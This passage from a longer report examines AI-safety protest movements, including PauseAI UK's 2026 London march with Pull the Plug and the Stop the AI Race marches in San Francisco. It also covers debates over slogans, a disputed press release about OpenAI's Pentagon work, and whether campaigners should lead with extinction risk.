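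One disadvantage of discussing AI in a broad coalition is that a list of everyone's concerns gives extinction and an annoying button one line each. The summaries were a useful record of what people had said, but a poor guide to what mattered most to them.

The gathering also lacked the main advantage of a real citizens' assembly, since people who have just marched against AI companies aren't representative of the population. It may have had other benefits, since strangers who talk for an hour are more likely to come to the next protest, and some of them may have heard the argument about extinction for the first time.

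### How many people marched?

Transformer estimated that 300 people were there at the busiest point. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly. Both figures could be right, since some people may have left before others arrived.

Other estimates vary. The Spectator, a conservative British magazine, reported about 100 people at the opening rally, and Real Media reported a couple of hundred. PauseAI claimed "more than 300" in its press release that day, though Miller later said that 300 was very uncertain because nobody could see the whole crowd at once. A volunteer's account in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) puts the number in the thousands, which is almost certainly wrong because it is so far above every other estimate.

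It is harder to say how many of them wanted a pause. Miller wrote in his review that the two groups were there in equal numbers, which would mean about 150 people each. A PauseAI supporter guessed that Pull the Plug had brought three times as many people as PauseAI, or about 225 to 75. Miller's estimate fits the sign-ups better. PauseAI UK had 227, which he said was more than Pull the Plug had, and if two-thirds of them came, that would be about 150. Many people supported both groups, so the marchers can't be divided exactly between the two.

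The split matters because PauseAI UK uses the size of its protests as evidence that it is growing. Its previous large protest in London drew a few dozen people. A reader of Miller's review complained that he had made the growth look faster by counting Pull the Plug's supporters in the February total. Miller accepted that the joint figure might exaggerate the trend, but noted that PauseAI's own sign-ups had also risen.

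Even the lower figure would be a large increase for PauseAI UK. The group called the event the largest protest ever to focus on AI, which may well have been true, but London regularly has marches hundreds of times that size on other issues.

### Too much politics and too much AI hype

A man at his first protest published an unhappy account of the march on LessWrong. He expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it soon, but otherwise thinks AI will be good for humanity. He is very like the techno-optimists in PauseAI's FAQ, and the march nearly put him off.

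He found it generically left-wing and hostile to big technology companies. One speaker attacked monopolies and companies' duties to their shareholders, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a monopoly or sold shares to the public. Another complained that nuclear reactors would power the new data centres, and seemed to assume that everyone present disliked nuclear power. Somebody handed out leaflets against designer babies, though he didn't blame the organisers for that. He liked Fournes's speech but hated one of the chants, and he thought the sensible parts of the day were obscured by the rest.

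By his estimate, about half the placards carried PauseAI's kind of message and a third were Pull the Plug's. He concluded that speakers do more than marchers to set the tone of a march. If so, equal numbers in the crowd weren't enough to protect PauseAI's message, and Miller might have done better to negotiate over who would speak. The man remained broadly positive about PauseAI and said he might attend another of its protests, but probably not one it organised with a group he disliked.

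The coalition may not have caused the problem. Another LessWrong reader recalled that the best speaker by far at a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI's offices in March 2024 was a woman who condemned AI companies for violence against Palestinians. Talented protest speakers have usually learned their skill in some other campaign. A movement of software engineers may need their help, and these speakers may also talk about their other causes.

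A full-time PauseAI volunteer, who had left AI research to campaign, thought the man's description was about right but drew a different conclusion. The march was meant for the general public, journalists and politicians, very few of whom read LessWrong. The volunteer judged that diluting PauseAI's message had done little harm and that the larger crowd was worth it, and also thought that people who fear losing control over their own lives could be led towards the argument about extinction. The volunteer is experienced, but nobody appears to have asked bystanders what they thought the march was for.

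On the other side, an attendee who had come for Pull the Plug thought there was far too much about superintelligence. The post *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* complains of "AI hype" from the speakers and organisers, and of talk about doom that had little to do with how most people encounter AI. Its author regards "AI" as a marketing term for many different technologies, often badly used, and thought it futile to ask companies to act morally when the economic system rewards the opposite. The author also found it a bit daft to march past offices that were closed for the weekend.

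The two critics heard the same speeches at the march, but one thought it was mostly about big technology companies and the other thought it was mostly about artificial general intelligence. Each probably noticed the parts that annoyed them most, so the march may have been fairly balanced.

But the second critic's complaint is harder for PauseAI to address, because the critic also objected to speakers who suggested AI could be wonderful if governments controlled it properly. PauseAI stresses the technology's power and promise partly to reassure engineers that it isn't hostile to them. Someone who thinks companies exaggerate what AI can do will hear this as free advertising. PauseAI can't easily please both kinds of ally, even if they all want the companies to slow down. The second critic still liked seeing such a mixed crowd and thought it had potential.

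Extinction Rebellion's volunteer was much happier. She wrote that the placards "weren't anti-technology" and that the marchers wanted a pause long enough for people to decide together what to build. Her pause could end after a public debate, whereas PauseAI's would continue until developers could build the systems safely. Critics call this kind of coalition a conflationary alliance, meaning that its members unite behind a single word or demand but understand it differently. The difference does no harm during a march, but it would matter a great deal if a government offered to hold the debate and then resume training.

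Not every marcher was clearly on one side. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, told Transformer he doubted that existing models could cause a catastrophe, but was alarmed by how fast they were improving. He most feared the scenario in Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He said he wasn't a Luddite but "wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity".

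### What the newspapers made of it

The unhappy marcher said his final opinion would depend on the news coverage. He would be glad he had gone if journalists wrote about extinction, but would regret adding to the crowd if they wrote about wicked billionaires. He thought the early coverage was surprisingly positive in a local London outlet and mixed in MIT Technology Review.

PauseAI's press release would have satisfied him. It led with the demand for a pause and quoted Russell comparing the race to superintelligence with Russian roulette. Transformer focused more on the coalition, and wrote that keeping it together would be the organisers' next test.

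The Spectator's *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (2026) mocked the event. Its writer complained that the marchers held up an ambulance for several minutes, and compared those who booed fossil fuels and nuclear power to cavemen howling at an eclipse. He argued that people had made the same predictions of mass unemployment about the silicon chip in the 1970s. He didn't name PauseAI or Pull the Plug, so Miller's work to keep the two apart had no effect on his readers. He did report that the crowd enthusiastically took up a chant about AI killing everyone. Readers of this account, the least sympathetic of these, were therefore told plainly about the fear of extinction, though the writer presented the people who held it as ridiculous.

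### One demand in San Francisco

In San Francisco, a campaign called Stop the AI Race demanded only that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if all the others credibly did the same.

Its first march took place in March 2026. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reports that nearly 200 people walked from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. They included academics, former employees of AI companies, and members of PauseAI and of QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT.

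The second march, on 11 July, went from OpenAI's office in Mission Bay to Anthropic's headquarters. Stop The AI Race advertised itself as the event's only presenter, so PauseAI seems to have supplied the campaign with marchers and an idea rather than organised it. The campaign demanded almost the same thing as PauseAI UK had in London, but it asked for a commitment to pause, which is stronger than a statement of support.

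The separation from PauseAI may even have helped turnout. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an organiser's account of the March event, notes that most attendees had not been to earlier protests such as PauseAI's. The organiser wasn't sure why, but suspected that timing and branding had both contributed. Nearly everyone came because they knew somebody who was going, and posters and leaflets attracted hardly anyone. A new name might make it easier to invite a colleague who had already decided that PauseAI wasn't for them.

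Although the July march had a single demand, a supporter who was urging employees of AI companies to attend warned them beforehand to expect a mixed crowd of nurses, artists, climate campaigners and people who refuse to use AI at all. The supporter argued that employees should come anyway, because they could credibly say that they understood the technology and still wanted it to slow down. The supporter added that if they stayed home to avoid crude slogans, people would hear only those slogans.

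The novelist Robin Sloan, who has experimented with language models for about ten years, joined the march. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, says he wouldn't have joined one about "the diffuse concept of 'AI BAD'". He was impressed that this march had an actual objective, which the companies could conceivably meet. He didn't want to outlaw language models, and thought businesses and researchers could spend decades working out how to use the existing ones. It was enough for him that nobody fully understood a technology with profound effects on the economy and on people's minds, and he didn't need to believe that it threatened extinction.

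Sloan shows that a narrow demand can attract someone whom a general protest against AI would repel. The unhappy marcher in London had similar tastes. PauseAI UK's demand was equally precise, but he heard it alongside several others, while Sloan had only one demand to consider. These are only two people, however, and neither approach had yet shown it could draw a large crowd. Sloan put the San Francisco turnout in the low hundreds, much like London's.

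The demand is also easier to meet than a demand for a pause, because a chief executive can promise to stop if every rival does, confident that at least one won't, and carry on as before. Sloan quoted a statement from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company, which said it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. He thought this was close to what the marchers wanted. By the end of November, Amodei was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, so the statement had evidently not committed the company to much. Such promises might still help diplomats by showing them which companies had said they wouldn't resist a treaty.

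### The London partners go their own ways

PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug later adopted different tactics. By October, Pull the Plug had about 300 members and an anonymous funder from the AI industry, and it had begun to disrupt events. Formosa Deportiva reports that a few Pull the Plug activists got into a technology industry dinner in London, unfurled a banner against Nvidia and shouted until people wrestled them out. In September, another member had climbed on a chair at an AI conference and made a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram and probably reached far more people than the February march.

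Fournes, quoted in the same report, called disruptive direct action "extremely counterproductive" because he thought it would let AI companies portray their opponents as criminals. PauseAI had responded to a similar disagreement with Stop AI by keeping its advocates out, but Pull the Plug had never been part of PauseAI and didn't need its permission.

PauseAI UK's next big march in London, on 21 November, went to Downing Street. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) names PauseAI UK as the organiser and reports placards about extinction and artificial general intelligence. The marchers Yeni Şafak quoted talked about the same topics, so PauseAI's message came across more clearly than in February.

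Miller had hoped the next protest would be at least twice as large as February's, or about 600 people. Anews reported "hundreds". The Russian news site Подмосковье сегодня, in *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»*, cited a correspondent for the state news agency TASS who put the crowd at about 1,000, most of them young. If the higher figure is right, PauseAI UK's march about its own demand drew three times as many people as the coalition march. But the second march followed a summer of alarming news about AI, which would probably have increased turnout whoever organised it.

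## What should a protest sign, chant or press release say?

A passer-by at a PauseAI protest reads a few placards, hears a chant or two, and will probably never look at the FAQ. If the protesters want the public to know that they accept most AI, they have very few words to say it in.

### "Careful Now"

Elmore, Miles and jacobjacob, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, discussed this problem in October 2023. Rob Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety, and jacobjacob is the forum name of the person who brought him and Elmore together. A few weeks earlier, both had protested outside Meta's building in San Francisco. Miles's sign there said "Careful Now", partly because he wasn't sure what else he could fit on a sign and fully endorse. (The words are presumably also a joke, since two priests in the Irish sitcom *Father Ted* picket a cinema with the same placard.)

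Miles thought AI policy was so complicated that he didn't know what governments should do. Shouting for a policy felt almost dishonest to him when he saw at least a 20% chance that it would make things worse. He said activists usually seemed to be yelling slogans too simple to be true. He compared his own way of thinking to making semiconductors in a clean room, where a speck of dirt can ruin the work, and politics to mud wrestling. He doubted that anyone could do both.

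Elmore replied that a slogan can be unspecific without being false. "Pause AI" doesn't say how long the pause should last or who would enforce it, but people don't expect those details from a placard. She thought they would take away the more general message that AI is dangerous and that they could support a solution that didn't involve building more of it. A reader of the dialogue made a similar point using Wittgenstein's idea of language games, in which the meaning of words depends on the activity they are part of. People recognize a protest sign and don't read it as they would a scientific paper.

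The three also considered adding words to "Pause AI". An old forum post had argued that anyone who wants to reach a large audience gets about five words, and the slogan uses only two. One suggestion was to add "but not sure", which Elmore called a terrible idea. More serious candidates were "Pause Frontier AI", "Pause AGI" and "Pause God-like AI". Elmore quite liked the last, but worried that some people would argue about whether an AI could be like a god. She thought extra qualifications often confuse people who already have roughly the right idea.

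"Pause Frontier AI" would describe PauseAI's policy much better than its name does. But few people outside the industry know what frontier AI is, so the added word would mostly reassure people who already understood the distinction. Those people still matter to PauseAI because they include the engineers it wants to win over. Another reader of the dialogue warned that oversimplified messages would make the movement lose support among AI researchers.

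Miles raised the same difficulty. He thought people could take "Pause AI" to mean halting all development and use of AI, which would delay narrow systems that might save many lives. Elmore answered, "I do mean pause development and deployment, I think." She wanted developers to have to prove their systems safe before going ahead, and she cared more about getting that across than about acknowledging AI's benefits, which she was happy to do in the right setting. She described herself as an independent organiser at the time, so this wasn't PauseAI's policy, but if one of the movement's leaders could take the slogan that broadly, a passer-by could too.

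Protesting at Meta had made Elmore wary of more detailed demands. *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, the announcement, asked the company to stop publishing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safety measures. Elmore thought the message was simple and was astonished by how many people misunderstood it. Someone on Twitter implied that she was racist because she must think foreign companies couldn't build equally powerful models themselves.

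Two people who commented on the announcement *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation* disagreed about how careful protesters need to be with their wording. One thought that protest organisers must choose words more carefully than people do elsewhere, because protests easily create a backlash. The other, who had worked in animal advocacy, said that much vaguer protests had helped campaigners in that movement win quite nuanced policies. This commenter thought precision matters more when campaigners talk to legislators and companies.

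The second commenter's division of labour seems sensible, and it lets Miles leave the protesting to somebody else. Miles ended up close to this position. He still didn't want to become an activist, but the conversation made him want somebody to do it. The sign "Careful Now" shows why, because he could defend it against any objection but it doesn't tell anyone what to be careful about.

### The Pentagon press release

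A press release has room for details that don't fit on a sign, so its writer has less excuse for omitting them. The most bitter argument about the movement's wording began with the press release for a protest that Elmore organised with Kirchner's group, No AGI, outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 12 February 2024.

Elmore had planned the protest about six weeks ahead as a general one against OpenAI. She distinguishes between a big ask and a small ask. The big ask is always to pause AI, and she believes it is the only part of the message most onlookers will ever know. The small ask is a narrower demand, usually tied to the news, that gives journalists a reason to cover the protest. PauseAI similarly tells its local organisers that a pause is a fairly clear demand but that they can often be more specific, for example by asking a particular politician to support one.

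On January 10th, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and a week later TIME reported that it would take the Pentagon as a client. Elmore decided that the protesters would demand a reversal, which was a small ask.

Elmore confused OpenAI's charter, which sets out its mission and guiding principles, with its usage policy, which sets rules for customers of its public service. She had quoted the charter in an early draft and began using the word "charter" for both. As a result, the press release accused OpenAI of rewriting its founding principles when it had changed its terms for customers. She repeated the mistake aloud so often that she half believed it, and her proofreaders missed it too.

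She was horrified when she discovered the error. She spent hours looking for every place it had appeared, replaced "charter" with "usage policy", and added an asterisk explaining the correction. She also told the protesters in their group chat. The protest went ahead with the same small demand. In the corrected description, PauseAI (2024) called on OpenAI to end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients, and said that nobody could trust a company whose "ethical and safety boundaries can be revised out of convenience".

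Mikhail Samin, who attended with a sign of his own, thought the corrected version was still misleading. He published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum making three main points about the facts:

- OpenAI had announced only that it was working on open-source cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans.
- The usage policy still forbade customers to develop weapons or harm people.
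- The old policy applied only to the public service, so it would never have stopped OpenAI from signing a separate contract with the Pentagon.

The description mentioned none of this. It went straight from the deleted ban on warfare to the Pentagon becoming a client, and Samin argued that readers would naturally assume OpenAI was going to help fight wars. He said that a housemate had lost interest in the protest after hearing the details, and that three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they thought the work might help Israel and might have stayed home if they had known what the work was. He thought that learning more about a protest's subject should make people more likely to join.

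Elmore answered that she had made a stupid mistake, felt terrible about it and done her best to correct it. She was deeply hurt by what she took as an accusation of lying, and spent part of the evening after the protest crying in a bathroom. She also rejected Samin's proposal that the effective altruism community create a mechanism to prevent misleading messages, saying that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and didn't need that community's approval.

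A third forum commenter tried to separate whether the description was misleading from whether it was deceptive. The commenter said that if they had known nothing about AI safety, read the description and later learned about the veterans and the cybersecurity tools, they would have felt significantly misled and probably stopped listening to the organisation. But they thought deception depended on the writer's intent, and they had no opinion about that.

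Elmore accepted some of this criticism. She wrote that, having thought about the issue for so long, she hadn't expected readers to assume the work involved weapons or combat, and that she was chagrined at having miscommunicated. Samin withdrew a claim about a co-organiser's high status among effective altruists. He said at first that he wasn't accusing Elmore personally of trying to deceive anyone, but later wrote that he thought the organisers probably knew the message was misleading.

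They never agreed about her intentions or about what they had told each other. Samin said he had warned her on 31 January that readers without the context might misunderstand the line about the Pentagon. Elmore said she had told him weeks before the protest that she had made her decisions and didn't need more of his input. He denied this and offered to publish their messages. Another commenter suggested that she had tried to tell him and he hadn't understood.

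The evidence that the description misled people is much better than the evidence that Elmore meant it to. She spent hours correcting a different error that made OpenAI look worse, which someone trying to deceive the public would hardly have done. By Samin's own account, she responded to his warning by asking how to anticipate such misunderstandings, and said she wouldn't write anything technically false. But that standard was too low, because the corrected description could still mislead people even if every sentence in it was true. PauseAI's rule against spreading rumours wouldn't have covered the problem either, because the Pentagon story wasn't a rumour.

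The demand didn't depend on the missing facts. A pacifist might object to any military work, including cybersecurity, and a campaigner might fear that one contract would lead to another. But readers needed the facts to decide whether they agreed, and stating them would have taken one more sentence.

Press coverage gives some support to both sides. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* repeated the claim that OpenAI had taken on the Pentagon as a client and quoted the demand at length, so the wording spread. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* said the work reportedly concerned cybersecurity. It also described artificial general intelligence as the protesters' main concern, which fits Elmore's belief that the big ask is the part that reaches people.

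The two groups' main demands were not identical. Kirchner told VentureBeat that nobody should build artificial general intelligence, and that people should look instead at ideas like whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer. That preference suggests he was not hostile to technology in general. The event description also included what he called "the Psychological Threat", the idea that many people find meaning in their work and don't want even a safe AI to do it. A reader could therefore come away with a demand about the Pentagon, a warning about extinction and an objection to automation, and be unsure which of them would satisfy the protesters.

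Two years later, OpenAI took on much more sensitive military work. Transformer reports that it replaced Anthropic as the AI provider for the American military's classified systems in the week of the February 2026 march in London. After an outcry, Altman said he was changing the agreement to forbid the surveillance of American citizens, but according to Futurism's *Against the Machine* he didn't mention autonomous weapons. Elmore's worry about where the first contract might lead looks more reasonable in hindsight. In 2024 she could accurately have said that the work was harmless so far, but that OpenAI had just removed one of its rules against harmful work.

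### Praise for AI in a press release

A press release is also the easiest place for PauseAI to say that it likes some technology, but the group doesn't always do so. Its release for a June 2023 protest in Parliament Square opened with a statement on extinction risk that hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of the leading laboratories had just signed (PauseAI, 2023). This made the protesters look less eccentric, because they could show that the industry's own leaders shared their fear.

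PauseAI UK spoke more warmly about AI ahead of a later protest over Google's promises to let independent bodies test its models. Islington Tribune's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* reports the campaign's view that AI has "amazing potential" as well as serious risks, including fake news, political polarisation and environmental damage. The protest's small demand was also unusually easy for an AI enthusiast to accept, because it concerned promises the companies had already made. In the same article, though, Miller accused the companies of "rushing to build AI that replaces humans", which works better in a newspaper but is less reassuring to engineers.

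PauseAI's *Core messaging and talking points* advises the organisation's representatives to use plain language that would suit a neighbour as well as a journalist. It advises them to begin with things people can already see, such as AI that writes emails or replaces customer service workers, and then explain that companies are building far more powerful systems. This approach is easy to follow and fairly balanced, since many people like having help with their emails. It takes several sentences, though, which works in an interview but is too long for a placard.

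### When do we want it?

Chants are shorter still, and they have to fit a rhythm. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reports that about 20 PauseAI protesters chanted "stop the race, it's not safe" outside the British government's technology department in London on 13 May 2024. One of them, Anthony Bailey, held a sign with the pun "The human race is Russian roulette".

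WIRED's article about that day's protests describes the London protesters hesitating over when they wanted safe AI. The traditional answer in a chant is "Now!", but these protesters believed that nobody yet knew how to make the most powerful systems safe, so they couldn't demand safe AI immediately. A pause fits the traditional chant much better because they can demand it immediately.

This is inconvenient for a movement that wants to sound friendly to technology. Unlike "Safe AI," which names something its supporters would like to have, "Pause AI" names only what they want to prevent. Bailey told Gordon that he understood new AI systems could bring benefits, which his sign didn't convey, but he worried that the most profitable ones would also be the easiest to lose control of.

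Chants also tend to turn uncertain beliefs into certain ones. At the London march in February 2026, one popular chant was "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" Anyone who thinks AI has a small chance of killing everyone can shout this sincerely, because it expresses a wish rather than a prediction. Another participant started "Anyone builds it we all die, it is time to pause AI", which rhymes but expresses the kind of certainty that PauseAI's communication strategy warns against. The unhappy marcher who wrote about that day on LessWrong felt conflicted even about the call-and-response in which the crowd promised to stop whatever bad thing the leader named, though he knew nobody was asking him for a forecast and didn't want the organisers to give up the technique.

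Stop AI (2025) advertised a protest outside OpenAI's office with the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" The slogan is very similar to PauseAI's chant, even though the two groups disagree strongly about tactics. Someone who heard both might not notice that PauseAI would allow development to resume.

### Reckless executives and techbros

PauseAI's protesters have also chanted about particular people. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum said that protesters had called Altman and Amodei evil. When others asked for evidence, the critic found a video in which protesters chanted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, a French AI company, "suck", and called Hassabis and Amodei "reckless". The critic admitted they might have misremembered the word "evil", but still thought such chants made the cause look ridiculous to people who knew little about it. A defender thought "reckless" was pretty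 tame for a protest and could easily imagine it in a successful campaign for an international pause.

The defender seems right about "reckless". The word criticises how executives run their companies, and people who love AI could agree that a company was taking too many risks. Amodei himself has called it reckless to build AI too fast. "Sucks" is cruder and gives no reason, so it does little to help PauseAI persuade people who work at those companies. PauseAI asks people in its spaces to criticise ideas, not people, and neither chant fits that rule perfectly.

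In February 2026 some of the London crowd shouted, "CEOs, back in the basement! Techbros, back in the basement!" ("Techbro" is a mocking word for a brash, privileged young man in the technology industry.) The unhappy marcher hated the chant and wrote that organisers should know this if they wanted people like him to enjoy protests. The chant wasn't about risk, safety or AI, and an unfriendly observer might well have called several of PauseAI's leaders techbros before they became activists.

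A commenter under the marcher's account said the chant started a long argument in PauseAI UK's chat about whether the word "techbro" helped or harmed the movement, and thought that opponents of the word had won in the end. This is one person's impression of a private discussion, and it doesn't show that the group adopted a rule. But it suggests that at least some members cared how the movement sounds to people who like technology, and were willing to give up an insult for their sake.

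### Which slogans suit a techno-optimist?

PauseAI's FAQ describes a gadget lover who uses AI at work and is afraid of what companies will build next. One test of a slogan is whether that person could hold it on a placard, and most of the placards that the organisers handed out in London pass. One read "If you can't steer, don't race", which criticises how companies are developing AI without objecting to the technology itself. Another carried a request that companies not build artificial general intelligence until experts agreed that it wouldn't cause human extinction. That is far more than five words, but it fitted on a placard and included both the target and the condition for starting again, and Miles might have been able to endorse it.

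"Stop the slop!" is harder to classify. Slop is the poor-quality text and pictures that people produce in bulk with AI, and a techno-optimist can find it as annoying as anyone. But the programs that make it already exist, and PauseAI would let people keep using them. Someone who joined to get rid of slop would be disappointed even if governments agreed to everything PauseAI asked for. The marcher stayed silent during this chant because slop wasn't what worried him.

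"Pull the plug!" was both a chant and the partner group's name. The group says it doesn't mean the words literally, but a stranger wouldn't know that, and the phrase suggests switching off machines that people use now. One placard had a swear word aimed at AI in general, and one man repeatedly shouted something about humans and "not for clankers", which the marcher could only partly make out. "Clanker" is an insult for robots that comes from *Star Wars*. Using it would conflict with Elmore's concern for AI systems that might become sentient.

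A few slogans were political without being hostile to technology. "Whose tech? Our tech!" implies that technology is worth owning. Transformer reports that outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and the crowd shouted "no!" each time. People can distrust Meta and still like their phones. These chants are still a poor fit for PauseAI, because they don't mention a pause and could come from almost any campaign against large technology companies.

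PauseAI's official language can be hard for a techno-optimist to repeat. In its communication strategy, PauseAI wants members to say that the race to build superintelligence is "not about US vs China, it's about humanity vs AI". PauseAI means that neither country can win a race to build something nobody can control. But on a placard, "humanity vs AI" would read as opposition to all AI, including the AI that PauseAI uses to translate its website.

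*You should come to the AI protest*, the appeal to AI company employees before the San Francisco march of July 2026, described swearing and disagreeable chants as part of building a coalition. That is a good attitude for someone deciding whether to attend, but it is less helpful to an organiser who has to decide what to print and who should speak.

Organisers have more control over placards than over chants, since they can print the placards and hand them out. In London, the unhappy marcher and his girlfriend could choose from placards in PauseAI's orange and black, with messages they endorsed. Anyone loud enough can start a chant, but people further away may not hear it. The person who started "Anyone builds it we all die" near the front of the march thought afterwards that this small success was the only thing that had made coming worthwhile. The unhappy marcher would probably have liked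 the chant, but he doesn't seem to have heard it.

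## Should PauseAI lead with extinction or accept any reason to pause?

PauseAI's organisers have to decide whether to tell strangers first that AI may take their jobs or that it may kill everyone. Most of the movement's leaders fear extinction more than any other effect of AI. But some people in PauseAI have believed that other reasons would attract more recruits, who could hear about extinction later. The two sides disagree largely about facts, such as how people join movements and what changes their minds, and researchers have begun to test some of these questions.

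### Two routes to a treaty

A campaigner who would recruit people on any concern expects roughly this to happen:

1. An illustrator joins PauseAI because companies have copied her pictures.
2. She meets members who fear extinction and gradually comes to share their fear.
3. Many other people join for reasons of their own, so politicians notice the movement.
4. The members, who by now mostly understand the danger, keep demanding a treaty until they get one.

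A campaigner who would put extinction first expects something else:

1. PauseAI tells people that AI could kill everyone and uses the news to illustrate the danger.
2. Fewer people join, but they join for the reason PauseAI cares about most.
3. They explain the danger to people they know, and alarming events make it easier to believe.
4. Voters and politicians who understand the danger accept a treaty strict enough to deal with it.

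Recruiting on any concern fails if the illustrator never joins. It also fails if she joins but still cares only about her pictures, since a better copyright law might then satisfy her. Leading with extinction fails if so few people join that politicians can ignore them. Elmore's case for accepting members with any concern doesn't require anyone to change their mind, because she thinks a pause would help with every member's fear.

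### An appeal to 80,000 artists

In 2025, a reader on LessWrong complained that groups like PauseAI were wearing people out with dire warnings. The reader thought most people would stare blankly at anyone who began by saying a superintelligence might take the planet apart. The reader suggested that if campaigners began with jobs and deepfakes, people might listen, and later be readier to act on the risk of extinction.

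Someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI Global replied that they used to think the same. They had expected people who supported a pause for any reason to eventually worry about extinction too, much as people who become vegan for environmental reasons usually come to accept the moral ones. This also seemed efficient, because more people would listen to the other reasons at first.

Recruiting these people was harder than the campaigner had expected. The campaigner got the organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but "literally got zero uptake". PauseAI also ran a few media campaigns about copyright, which attracted little attention. The campaigner still wasn't sure why these efforts had produced no victories to build on, but thought any success would have led PauseAI in the wrong direction.

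The campaigner now believed that everything PauseAI did should put extinction "front-and-centre". Protests could still be about something in the news, but the campaigner regarded this as a compromise that needed care. They gave the example of the protest outside Google DeepMind in the summer of 2025, over promises the company had made at a summit in Seoul. They doubted that humanity's survival depended on those promises, but thought DeepMind had plainly broken them. The signs, speeches and even a comic sketch presented extinction as a major reason to care.

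The campaigner was arguing against their own earlier view, which makes the account more believable, but it covers only one Facebook appeal and a few media campaigns. The size of the group also makes the failure sound worse than it was. If Facebook showed the appeal to one group member in 20, and such appeals recruit one in 2,000 of the people who see them, PauseAI would have gained two new members, which isn't very different from none.

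The artists may also have ignored the appeal because it came from strangers, in which case a message about extinction might have done just as badly on Facebook. When PauseAI's leaders asked for support in mid-2026, they cited research showing that people mostly join movements because someone they trust already has. One study looked at applicants to Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All of them believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, not in how strongly they believed. Most people at the first Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco likewise came because they knew somebody who was going.

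The appeal to the artists produced no recruits, so it can't show whether recruits come to fear extinction. Still, the comparison with vegans may be too hopeful. Someone who has given up meat for the climate is already doing what an animal activist wants, and can agree with her without giving up anything more. An illustrator who came to fear extinction would have to accept that copyright was a lesser problem, and that the image generators she hates weren't what PauseAI most wanted to stop. PauseAI could learn how often recruits make this change by asking them what worries them most when they join and again a year later.

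### Does the public have to understand superintelligence?

When Miller announced the London coalition march on LessWrong, he wrote that the vast majority of people in AI safety favoured such coalitions in theory but had misgivings once they had to work with groups that didn't emphasise existential risk.

One of them doubted that support was so widespread. This reader worried that such conflationary alliances would backfire, and thought they already were to some extent in the current American administration. Miller said he had only anecdotes, but that most people he had talked to liked the idea of using other concerns about AI as a "force multiplier on shared policy goals".

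Another reader thought the main problem was that people didn't understand that AI was steadily becoming more capable, and that companies really were trying to build something more capable than any human, partly by having AI improve itself. This reader thought people also needed to understand the alignment problem and the race that made it hard for anyone to stop alone.

The reader found these points hard to get across because audiences, even people who worked at AI companies, tended to imagine a much more competent chatbot instead of a system that could outwit its opponents. Talking about present harms usually made this worse, unless the speaker connected them to the difficulty of controlling AI.

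The reader would have felt differently if experts had already designed effective, politically feasible policies that needed only a big enough coalition. But the policies that would help were radical. They might include negotiating an international pause with China and forbidding private individuals to own more than eight GPUs, the processors that companies use to train AI. The reader thought such policies were realistic only if the people who had to support them understood the danger fairly accurately.

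This is a good argument against relying on people who simply dislike AI. A musician angry about copied songs may gladly call for a pause, but she has little reason to support limits on the hardware her neighbour can own. If those limits were unpopular, she would probably be among the first to leave the movement.

On the other hand, people have supported arms control because of harms to their daily lives. In the late 1950s, many turned against nuclear testing because radioactive fallout was getting into milk. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They continued to test underground, which kept most of the fallout out of milk but let the arms race go on. A campaign about present harms from AI might likewise produce a treaty, but governments would have an incentive to limit it to those harms.

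### PauseAI's case for numbers

PauseAI's leaders answered this question in the mid-2026 appeal by imagining a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on extinction and more or less believes it. She does nothing, because no voter has written to her about it and acting would mean a fight with an industry her government is courting. If many of her constituents had been writing to her for six months, the same briefing might have persuaded her to act.

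They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that politicians take a movement seriously when it shows worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, politicians mostly notice how many people cared enough to write to them and might remember the issue at the next election, so the letters don't have to be well written.

Fournes also compares politicians who privately worry about AI to fund managers, drawing on his time in quantitative finance. A manager who loses money in a year when everyone else does can blame the market and keep his clients, but one who loses money alone will probably lose them. Politicians would likewise suffer more for being early and wrong than for being wrong along with others, so a visible movement makes it safer for them to speak.

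PauseAI's leaders don't take this argument as far as recruiting anybody. They say they need a "broad church" to become large enough within two or three years, by which they mainly mean people from across the political spectrum. They also want the movement to focus squarely on catastrophic risk. They list drifting from their mission and looking like Luddites among the ways they could fail, and they plan to keep their distance from general hostility to AI. Tilly's list includes unity as well as numbers, and a crowd that disagreed about why it was there would show little unity.

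The leaders also argue that public concern about AI will keep rising whatever PauseAI does. If nobody organises that concern around a peaceful demand, they expect people to express it in vaguer or more hostile ways, which could make anyone who worries about AI safety look disreputable.

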